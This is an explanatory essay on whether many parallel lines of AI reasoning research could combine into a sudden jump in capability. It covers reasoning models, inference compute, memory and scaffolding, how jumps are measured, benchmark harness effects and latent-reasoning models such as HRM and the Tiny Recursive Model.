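# Could many parallel lines of research on human-like reasoning produce sudden jumps in AI capability?

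## The question and the ideas behind it

Research on AI reasoning aims to make AI systems better at working through a problem before they answer. Many groups are pursuing this at the same time in different ways. Some train models to write out intermediate steps. Others give models a memory, have them search among several possible answers, or look for ways to let them learn after their main training has ended. Each of these approaches counts as one line of research, however many groups work on it. The question is whether results from many lines could combine to produce a sudden jump in capability, or whether they will only continue a steady trend. A sudden jump means progress that arrives all at once and equals at least some stated number of years of progress at the earlier rate.

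### How language models learn and answer

Most of these systems have a language model at their core, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. It uses a neural network, made up of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and the weights hold what the model has learned. During pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge.

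Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and uses a different signal. The model produces its own attempts, and the training procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. People sometimes judge the attempts, but in mathematics and programming a program can often do so by checking the answer. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate existing text, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens whatever way of working earns the reward, even if nobody deliberately demonstrated it. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a paper on the American law school admission test, cites earlier work in which rewarding outcomes alone was enough to bring out backtracking, self-questioning and the exploration of alternative solutions.

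A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through reinforcement learning to write out reasoning steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" straight away and then gives a strained explanation for each clue, such as that white sugar looks dark in coffee. The reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly settles on the coffee bean, though its written reasons for preferring it are rather muddled.

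Generating all that extra text takes computation. Inference compute is the computation a model uses when someone runs it, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A system can use more of it by writing a longer chain of thought, revising a draft, or producing twenty answers and keeping the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as an empirical finding that more inference compute can solve problems that larger base models cannot. The LSAT paper cites a result in which well-allocated inference compute matched the gain from making a model ten times larger.

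Some of these methods do not change a model's weights. *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) contrasts them with training methods, which typically require access to the weights, more data or a lot of computing power. A group that doesn't own a model can therefore still work on how models reason.

### Memory and scaffolding

A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. During a session it can draw on its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at one time, but nothing in that window carries over to the next session unless another system stores it. Seth Herd, a cognitive scientist who writes about AI alignment, compares such a model to an office worker with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never gets better at the job. His *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) describes several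 remedies and the kind of human memory each resembles. Software can summarise the state of a task to fit the context window, which is roughly what working memory does for people. It can also store past results outside the model and fetch the relevant ones later, much as people recall past events. Or developers can train the model further on new material, which is closer to how people acquire general knowledge and skills. However, retrieval often misses the most relevant item, and further training takes time and can damage what the model already knew. These remedies are steps towards continual learning, in which a model retains what it learns from new experience after its main training, without losing older knowledge.

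Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it plan, store notes and use tools. AutoGPT, an early example from 2023, uses a simple loop. A user types in a goal, and a script prompts the model to split it into subgoals. The model proposes an action, such as a web search, and the script carries it out and adds the result to the context window. The script then prompts the model to check whether it has met the subgoal. Depending on the reply, the script has the model try again or move on to the next subgoal. A model that uses scaffolding to pursue goals in this way is an AI agent.

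An AI system's capability depends on the combination of the model and the software around it. For this reason, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends testing whole systems. It acknowledges the drawback that the same model will look more or less intelligent depending on the software, as a person might with or without a calculator.

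### What "human-like" means

Human-like reasoning here covers five abilities: working through a problem in steps, planning, remembering events, checking one's own work, and learning from experience. All five have a place in the list of ten cognitive faculties that Burnell and colleagues drew from psychology and neuroscience. Planning comes under executive functions in their scheme, and checking one's own work under metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. (The list also has perception, attention and social cognition, among others.)

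Burnell and colleagues state that their faculties concern what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so. Evidence about how models reason supports that caution. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared about 192,000 written reasoning traces from 18 models with 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. They looked for 28 elements of reasoning described by cognitive scientists, such as verification, backtracking and breaking a problem into parts. Nearly every element appeared in the models' traces, but the models used them differently from people. Models most often started to build a solution before they had set out what the problem was. When people went wrong, their reasoning became incoherent, whereas wrong model traces still read well.

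Readable steps are weak evidence of how a model reasons. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were trained on several kinds of reasoning trace and people rated the traces. Those from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy the most, but people found them the least predictable and comprehensible. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) found some evidence of convergence, as extended reasoning moved models towards human-like strategies of inference. That result comes from a single behavioural model of one kind of task, so "human-like" is best read as a research aim or a description of function.

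### The argument for a jump

The clearest statement of the case is a post that Herd published in April 2023, *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*. A cognitive architecture is a design for a mind out of separate parts, such as memory and decision-making, that work together. Herd proposed putting a language model at the centre of one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models on their own lack capacities that people have. He named goal-directed agency, executive function, episodic memory (memory for particular events) and sensory processing.
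2. Many groups can add these capacities at once, including small firms and individuals, because scaffolding costs little to develop next to a new model.
3. In people, these capacities strengthen one another.
4. Their software counterparts will strengthen one another too.
5. The additions may therefore be worth more together than the sum of what each is worth alone, and progress may compound.

Advances that fit the last line complement each other. Herd's example is an agent that fails to order a hairbrush online. A store of past episodes is of limited use if the agent searches it with the whole messy situation as the cue. The search improves if the model first works out which part of the task went wrong. If the order itself failed, the agent can look up earlier orders on similar websites. If it never found a hairbrush, it can look for occasions when the item went by another name. Memory in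 turn makes the self-monitoring more useful, because the agent can keep its plan and return to it.

Some of the premises are more secure than others. The premise that models lacked important capacities remained true well after 2023. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposed testing AI with the kinds of tests psychologists use on people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) summarizes the results for systems from 2024 and 2025 as strong knowledge alongside critical deficits, notably in storing long-term memories. Newer models may have different gaps.

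The number of groups at work can overstate the number of separate lines of research, because even a thousand papers can pursue only a handful. Li and colleagues surveyed 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that 46% examined step-by-step organisation, while only 9% examined working backwards from a goal.

Burnell and colleagues agree that people's basic faculties interact and build on one another. They also expect that a serious weakness in even one of their ten faculties would leave a system unable to do some tasks that most people can do. A jump might therefore happen if one missing capacity is the bottleneck, the weakest necessary component that limits the whole system. Supplying it could make earlier advances in other capacities more useful.

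Herd's argument depends most on the step from people to software, which is also the hardest step to defend without experiments. If AI systems resemble brains only in function, their parts may not help one another as a brain's parts do. A test by Li and colleagues gives suggestive but mixed evidence. They instructed models to follow the order of steps found in successful reasoning. The strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points in accuracy on loosely defined problems and 18.8 points on dilemmas. The effect of the instructions did depend on what a model could already do, as Herd's argument requires, but weaker models lost accuracy.

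Even if every premise holds, a sudden jump does not follow, because compounding progress could make capability rise faster without a jump. A jump also requires several additions to start working at about the same time, or a bottleneck to be removed abruptly. Herd wrote in 2023 that first versions of each addition already existed, and he expected no long delays in extending them, but he did not claim that they would mature together.

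His later writing is more cautious about the route. In the 2025 post on memory, he reported that agent development was meeting "more challenges than I initially feared", but still held open the possibility of "nonlinear progress from cognitive synergies". In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, he noted that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning had largely eclipsed early scaffolds such as tree-of-thought, in which a model explores several branches of reasoning. He had already written in 2023 that continued work on large models might overtake the whole approach. The shift to reasoning models counts against the picture of many small groups each supplying a part, but not against complementarity itself, since one developer can combine advances inside one model. In academic philosophy, Cameron Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot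 with Itself* explores a similar starting idea, that language models could be components of larger cognitive architectures, where they might do some of the work that inner speech does for people.

### The argument for a smooth trend

The opposite intuition is that more parallel research makes a jump less likely, because many small contributions average out. Suppose that N gains of equal size arrive independently in an average year, and that their effects add. The number of gains in a given year then typically varies by about √N, so progress varies by about 1/√N of its average. That is half the average with four gains a year, but only a tenth with a hundred, which would be hard to see on a chart.

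The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the gains are independent and add together, which Herd denies. If gains multiply one another or are held back by a common bottleneck, they no longer average out in this way, though how far they depart from it depends on exactly how they combine. One very large gain among the hundred would also break the averaging. Progress can also speed up without a jump, as AI progress seems to have done since 2024.

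The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to doubt that very large gains come all at once. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he predicts that continual learning won't be "a singular one-and-done achievement". He compares it to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be powerful, and developers were still improving it five years later. He expects one laboratory to make some initial progress on continual learning, rivals to work out how, and each to improve on it slightly. He thinks human-level performance is perhaps another five to ten years of progress away. He adds that researchers keep solving what they thought was the last bottleneck and then finding others.

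Patel's point about rivals mainly concerns which company leads. Quick imitation stops one company from keeping an advance to itself, but it does little to prevent jumps in the best score that any company has reached, and it might even bring complementary advances together sooner. His point about partial versions does count against a jump. Yet he grants that fully solved continual learning would be decisive if it appeared suddenly. He and Herd could agree on the value of a complete human-like learner and still disagree about whether it will arrive all at once or in stages.

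### What has to be settled

- Which measure of capability to use, and how large and how fast a rise on it must be to count as a sudden jump.
- How many lines of research are really distinct, first in reasoning and inference and then in memory and learning after training, and how far each has come.
- Whether advances add, multiply or wait on a bottleneck, and what happened when experimenters combined several of them.
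- How often other technologies have jumped, and whether AI's own record already contains jumps.
- Whether AI that helps with AI research changes the answer.
- What probability all this supports, and how it compares with published forecasts.

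## Choosing a measure and deciding what counts as a sudden jump

In their arguments, neither Herd nor Patel specifies how large a jump must be or which test should show it, so they could look at the same new model and disagree about whether it was a jump. We can test a claim about a sudden jump once we have specified a quantity, its past trend, and how large a departure from that trend would count.

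### Years of progress at once

A convenient unit for the departure is years. It comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the working rules of a research group that looked for jumps in the history of technology. The calculation takes the new score, subtracts the score that the old trend predicted for the same date, and divides the difference by the old trend's yearly gain:

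jump in years = (new score − predicted score) ÷ old yearly gain

Suppose the best score on some index has been rising by 15 points a year and the latest record is 150. At that rate, the best score six months later would be 157.5. If a model scores 172.5 on that date, it is 15 points above the trend. This is a one-year jump because 15 points is a year's progress at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts gives a larger example, in which a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of growth at the earlier rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Because this method subtracts the time that has passed, if a technology stands still for a century and then makes up the expected progress in one step, that step does not count as a jump.

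For quantities that grow by a constant factor instead of a constant amount, the calculation uses doublings. If a quantity has doubled every year, and a new system reaches eight times the last record one year later, the quantity has doubled three times when the trend predicted one doubling. The two extra doublings make this a two-year jump.

The size of a jump depends heavily on the old trend, and choosing that trend takes judgement. AI Impacts' researchers used a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly had another shape, and they decided case by case how far back the relevant trend went. In the invented example, an analyst who thinks the index was rising by 10 points a year would have predicted 155. The model is 17.5 points above this prediction, a jump of 1.75 years at that rate. Assuming a lower rate makes the jump larger because it lowers the prediction and makes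 each point equal to more time. AI Impacts required at least two earlier data points, and used "robust" only for clear departures from an established trend.

The group reported jumps of ten years or more and called those of 100 years or more large. These thresholds are too high for reasoning models, which date only from September 2024, though they may suit ships and cotton gins. A ten-year jump would take several times as much progress as reasoning models have made so far. A threshold of one to three years is more useful for them.

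### Level shift, slope change and feedback loop

Jumps of the same size can be followed by different rates of progress. A level shift is a one-time rise above the trend, after which progress continues at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. In a feedback loop, each gain in capability makes the next come sooner, so the rate keeps rising. The table shows how each would affect an index that had been gaining 15 points a year, if it began after year 1.

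| Year | Old trend | Level shift of 30 points | Slope change to 30 points a year | Feedback loop (each yearly gain 1.5 times the last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 115 | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| 2 | 130 | 160 | 145 | 138 |
| 3 | 145 | 175 | 175 | 171 |
| 4 | 160 | 190 | 205 | 222 |
| 5 | 175 | 205 | 235 | 298 |

In year 3 the three departures lie within four points of one another, so they cannot be distinguished from a single reading. They differ more clearly in how the gap between each column and the old trend changes over time. The gap stays at 30 points after the level shift, widens by 15 points a year after the slope change, and widens faster every year in the feedback loop. AI Impacts was cautious about this. Its researchers did not change the rate they expected from then on after one jump, but they did after two in a row.

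The frequency of readings also affects whether a change looks sudden. With one reading a year, even the slope change looks like a one-year jump in year 2, when the index is 15 points above the old trend. Monthly readings would show that gap growing by a little over one point a month.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares several curves fitted to the same data. One is a single straight line. Another gives reasoning models a separate line that can start higher and rise faster, allowing for both a level shift and a change in slope. A third lets the trend break at one date if the better fit justifies the added complexity. In one version of the data, Epoch also interpolates between successive records, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. Its main conclusions held in all four versions of the data.

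Feedback loops matter most to people who expect AI to take over AI research. Forethought, another research organisation, considers it plausible that fully automating that research would make software progress faster and faster even if hardware did not improve.

A forecast of rapid progress may not specify whether that progress includes a sudden jump. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey question about whether AI might make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This could happen through a single jump worth four years of progress, on top of two years at the old rate, or through two years at triple the old rate with no jump.

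### How a measure can create or hide a jump

An older dispute about language models was about how testers score an answer. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. For example, on a test of short sums such as three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, and then accuracy rose sharply in a model with 13 billion weights. Some techniques followed the same pattern. Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion weights.

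In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had produced most of these cliffs. Suppose that a model gets each small piece of an answer right with probability *p*, and that the tester gives credit only if all *L* pieces are right. If errors are independent, the chance of credit is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^L. A steady rise in *p* can then look abrupt. For a task with ten steps:

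| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The effect is larger on longer tasks. If a task has 100 steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 95% to 99% increases the chance of completing the whole task correctly from about 0.6% to 37%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged, and a model that checks its work may fix a mistake.

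Tests supported this explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same GPT-3 family answers to arithmetic problems by how far each was from the correct string of digits, and the sudden rise in accuracy became a smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also looked at abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Sparse data may also have made the improvement look more sudden, because the GPT-3 family then available had no models between 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, a 26-fold gap.

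Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scores could disguise gradual gains. On six of their tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the right answer improved while accuracy was still near chance. But they doubted that this was the whole explanation, because they also saw emergence on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get a long answer exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answered this objection by pointing out that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit for moving closer to the right option. When they rescored one family of models with partial credit, the jumps disappeared.

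The sharp score still matters, because someone who needs a ten-step job done cares about the whole job. A model that succeeds nine times in ten is far more useful to that person than one that succeeds one time in three. Whether the change is also sudden depends on how quickly accuracy on each step rises. If that accuracy takes four years to rise from 0.80 to 0.99, neither measure will show a jump on any single day. The original dispute was about differences between small and large models, and those differences become sudden jumps over time only if developers cross the critical size in one step.

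Later evidence has not settled the question. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain them. However, the models were small, and changes in vocabulary are very different from a jump in useful capability at the frontier, the best score that any model has reached. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that particular capabilities can appear unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. They gave the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply when prompted to work step by step, and reported that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

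According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, the evidence for a claimed jump is stronger if the jump persists across different metrics, prompts and subsets of the questions. The best evidence would also identify a mechanism inside the model that accounts for the new ability, for example by showing that the ability disappears when researchers disable that mechanism.

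Scores can also hide jumps. If a model already gets 95% on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, its successor can score at most five points higher, however much better it is. And if every model scores zero on a benchmark, the benchmark won't show any progress until one of them scores above zero.

### The objection that capability has no natural scale

Years of progress is a less firm unit than it may look, because it is based on scores whose own units are doubtful. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but no one has shown that one point on an AI benchmark is the same difference in capability anywhere on its scale. A student who answers six questions out of ten correctly is probably better at mathematics than one who answers four, but it would be odd to conclude that the first is 50% better. On this view, test scores can rank models,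 but the distances between scores have no clear meaning.

Combining many tests does not remove the difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. The estimate assumes that benchmark scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve of the same basic form for every benchmark. A different curve might fit about as well but change the gaps between models' ECI scores. The research organisation METR measures a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Hours are a real unit, but equal increases in hours may not be equal increases in capability. A move from four hours to ten adds more hours than all earlier progress combined, but few people would call it a bigger advance.

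An apparent acceleration could therefore come from the index. If test designers respond to reasoning models with harder tests that separate those models more finely, the same improvement in a model would produce a larger difference in score. The trend would then steepen even though models were improving no faster. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew nearly twice as fast from April 2024, and pointed to a similar acceleration in METR's time horizon. If both measures came to depend on such tests at about that time, their agreement is weaker support for a real acceleration than it seems. Epoch's checks with different versions of the data do not settle this, because they concern how to treat releases, not which tests enter the index.

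The best reply is that measuring a jump in years requires only an estimate of when the old trend would have reached the new score, not a natural scale. Stretching the scale moves the trend and the score together, so the date stays the same. For example, a time horizon might go from one hour to two and then to four in successive years, and a model might reach 32 hours a year later. If the doubling had continued, the trend would have reached 32 hours three years after it reached four, so the model is two years early whether the chart shows hours or doublings.

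The answer can change with a different view of how the old trend would have continued. Someone who extends the latest gain of two hours a year in a straight line will calculate that the extra 28 hours represent 14 years of progress, and so find a jump of 13 years. This is a disagreement about forecasting, and the earlier data count against the straight-line forecast because one, two and four hours do not lie on a straight line.

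The reply fails if the old and new models took different tests, and it gets weaker the further the new score lies beyond all earlier scores. Sensible precautions are to fix the tests in advance, run the old models on them too, and check whether the jump also appears on measures that are built differently. Gradual changes in the tests are a bigger problem for claims about a change in slope than for claims about a jump, because a new model and the record-holder from a few months earlier will mostly have taken the same tests.

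### Keeping the test setup fixed

Burnell and colleagues acknowledged that results depend on scaffolding, which testers call a harness. This dependence can also distort a jump. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals a player must work out without instructions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation published two results on the same day. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

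The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning-effort setting, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

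In July, OpenAI had made the case for these features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that they raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figures, but ARC Prize's measurements for Astra confirm how much the harness affects scores.

Mixing the two setups inflates the apparent jump. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many reports, including one by TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a difference of 92 points. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where the difference is 55 points. Even that overstates the advance at the frontier, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had already scored 30.2%, which makes Astra's gain at most about 33 points. Nvidia also built a harness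 in which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, so the near-perfect score was not unique to Astra.

A fixed harness is right for comparing models, but it can leave out part of what Herd had in mind. Keeping reasoning from one move to the next is a form of memory, and an advance in memory software would not show up in a harness that lacks it. The solution is to keep two records, one for models in a common minimal harness and one for whole systems with the best software available, and to compare each new result only with earlier results in the same record. ARC Prize now labels its published results by harness, which makes this possible.

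ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", and the gain was large. But the benchmark dates only from 2026, so there is little past trend for calculating how many years of progress the gain represents. A score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room to measure the next advance.

### A question with a definite answer

The ECI is better suited to a forecast, because it has a longer record and no fixed maximum. A usable question would be: *Will the best ECI score rise by at least 17.5 points within any period of three months between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028?*

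- The metric is the highest ECI score of any released model, dated by the model's release.
- The baseline is 14 points a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. This predicts 3.5 points in three months.
- The threshold is one extra year of progress, or 14 points on top of those 3.5.
- The window is the two years named in the question, and the whole three-month period must fall inside it.
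- The source is Epoch AI's public table as it stands on 31 March 2029. All scores must come from that edition, since new test results can shift the estimates for older models.

The three-month period prevents a company from hiding a jump by releasing it in several small versions. It also excludes most changes in slope. If the yearly rate doubled, the frontier would gain only seven points in three months, and the rate would have to rise fivefold to reach the threshold. Measurement error is unlikely to affect whether a gain counts as a jump, since Epoch's 90% interval for the reasoning model o1 runs only from 140.9 to 143.7. Anyone who considers a one-year jump too small can raise the threshold to 31.5 points for two years or 45.5 for three.

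## Counting the lines of research: reasoning and inference

A rise of 17.5 index points in three months would take either one very large advance or several that arrive close together. The chance of several arriving together depends on how many separate lines of research there are. Four of them concern how a model reasons and uses computing time while it answers: training models on problems whose answers a program can check, using more inference compute on each question, letting models reason in internal states instead of text, and joining language models to software that checks proofs.

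### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Companies first used reinforcement learning on language models to make them more helpful. People compared a model's replies, a second network learned to predict which replies people preferred, and its scores served as the reward. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can replace that network, for example by running a program against tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites such checks as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models.

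*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the basic procedure:

1. The model receives a question with a known answer.
2. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a final answer in a fixed format.
3. A script extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer, or 0 if it doesn't.
4. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded solutions more likely, and the cycle starts again with new questions.

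Only the final answer earns the reward, so a solution that reaches the right number by a faulty step still scores 1.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made DeepSeek-R1, trains the model by having it attempt each question several times and comparing each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the wrong ones are 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes part of this algorithm's success to its focus on tasks with checkable rewards.

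The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain a correct solution. If it succeeds once in ten, 57% will. Early attempts at this kind of training achieved little, because models went wrong during long chains of reasoning and rarely reached a correct answer that could be rewarded. By 2024 base models had become reliable enough for the method to work. So a gradual improvement in one component can make a nearly useless method effective, which is one way steady progress can produce something like a jump.

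OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, came out in September 2024. It scored about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the right field can mostly answer. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing in 2023, though o1 also had a better base model. DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results by January 2025, unusually quickly for a large-scale AI result. Kimi k1.5, from another Chinese company, used the same general approach.

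Frontier systems still depend on this training. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, describes GPT-6 Astra as a reasoning model trained with checkable rewards. In his judgement, better training recipes and data explain most of its success. He also describes how the method is spreading beyond mathematics and programming to computer use. According to press reports, OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac computers for reinforcement learning. In computer-use training, the model receives a task and a screenshot, and predicts a mouse movement or key press. Software carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. Once the task has succeeded or failed, a checking program supplies the reward. Raschka found that Astra's clearest lead over other models is in computer use.

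Operating a computer is a much broader skill than solving equations, but a program can still check whether a file was saved or a form submitted. It takes far longer to find out whether a business strategy was good, and people may never agree on whether a novel is good. The evidence for large gains is weakest in work that is this hard to judge.

### Spending more inference compute

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model try again. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

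1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Even a model that usually fails will then produce a correct answer sooner or later:

| Number of tries | Succeeds 1% of the time | Succeeds 5% of the time | Succeeds 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | nearly 100% |

In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its tries are not independent. Suppose it solves an average of five out of a hundred questions with one try at each. If it always solves the same five, it will still solve only five with a hundred tries at each.

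The formula gives the chance that at least one answer is correct, which doesn't help someone who can't tell which one it is. One remedy is to take a majority vote. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time will be right about 98% of the time by majority vote over 101 independent tries. But if it is right only 40% of the time, the vote will be wrong about 98% of the time. Voting favors the answer the model already tends to give, so it cannot select a correct answer that the model rarely produces.

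A checker can. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers that it lets through, and assume that it accepts every right one. The proportion of accepted answers that are right is then

*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If the model is right 1% of the time and the checker passes 5% of wrong answers, only 17% of the accepted answers will be right. Going from a hundred tries to a thousand produces more accepted answers, but the share that are right stays at 17%. With a perfect checker, *f* is zero, every accepted answer is right, and extra tries give the gains shown in the table. A set of program tests can come close to this, but a language model judging another model's essay probably does not, and its error rate is hard to measure.

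In search, the system extends several lines of reasoning a little way, uses a judge to score the unfinished work, drops the weak lines and extends the rest. This avoids wasting computation on hopeless starts, but a mistaken score can eliminate the right line early on.

Some of the clearest recent gains come from puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reviews work on a very small network that solves 87.4% of a set of extremely hard Sudokus in a single run. A successor reached 98.75% by running many times with random noise and choosing among the runs using a learned estimate of whether each answer is correct. Sudoku suits this method unusually well because each puzzle has exactly one solution, so the estimate can be trained on answers that are clearly right or wrong.

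Frontier systems routinely use more inference compute. OpenAI offers Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, and Google has described its Deep Think mode for Gemini as exploring many ideas in parallel. o1's science results suggest that longer reasoning also helps outside mathematics. Voting works in any subject where answers are short enough to match one another, but not for reports or designs, because no two attempts will be the same. For those, the gain from making many attempts depends on how well a judge can pick the best one.

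### Reasoning in internal states

A reasoning model normally turns each step into words and reads them back. Inside the network, the same information exists as long lists of numbers, which can hold more than the single word the model picks. Latent reasoning feeds these numbers back through the network before the model produces any text.

Raschka explains one version, the looped transformer, with a small model called Nanbeige4.2-3B. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes its input through a stack of blocks, each with its own weights. Nanbeige has 22 blocks and sends the output of the first pass through them again, which gives 44 steps of processing with only 22 sets of block weights. Compared with a model that has 44 different blocks, this saves memory for weights but hardly any computation.

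Two much smaller networks drew wide attention to latent reasoning in 2025. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases its design on the different speeds at which brain regions work. The model (HRM) has a fast module for details and a slow one for planning. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow module's state stays fixed. The slow module then uses the result to update once. This cycle repeats before the network reads out an answer. An outer loop feeds the outcome back through the whole network until a learned signal stops it.

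HRM has only 27 million weights and learned from about a thousand examples. Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's far larger o3-mini scored 34.5%.

The foundation behind the test then checked the claim. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports 32% on puzzles that the developers had not seen, and just 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. To find out which component was responsible, the researchers changed one at a time:

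- They replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size. It came within about five percentage points of HRM, without any tuning.
- They varied the number of outer loops. One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one loop to eight doubled the score.
- They trained with many loops but allowed only one at test time. The score was still more than 15 points higher than that of a model trained with one loop, so refinement mattered most during training.
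- They removed the other training puzzles and kept only the worked examples from the puzzles in the test. The score fell from 41% to 31%, which means that most of it came from learning those particular puzzles.

The part modelled on the brain thus contributed little. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a label and cannot handle puzzles whose labels were not in its training data, so its score is weak evidence of general reasoning.

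Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped HRM's biological rationale and got better results. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses a single two-layer network with 7 million weights. It keeps a current answer and a scratch state, updates the scratch state six times, revises the answer, and repeats. She reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1, 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and 87.4% on the hard Sudokus, where HRM had scored 55%. Sudoku accuracy fell to 56.5% when she went back to HRM's shortcut of learning only from the last steps of each recursion.

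Later work has attributed even more of the result to ordinary causes. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that a substantial part of the score came from solving altered copies of each puzzle and voting on the answer. Glass and colleagues merged the answer and the scratch state into one. Earlier attempts to do this had greatly reduced accuracy, but theirs beat the published ARC-AGI-1 result by 5.4 points.

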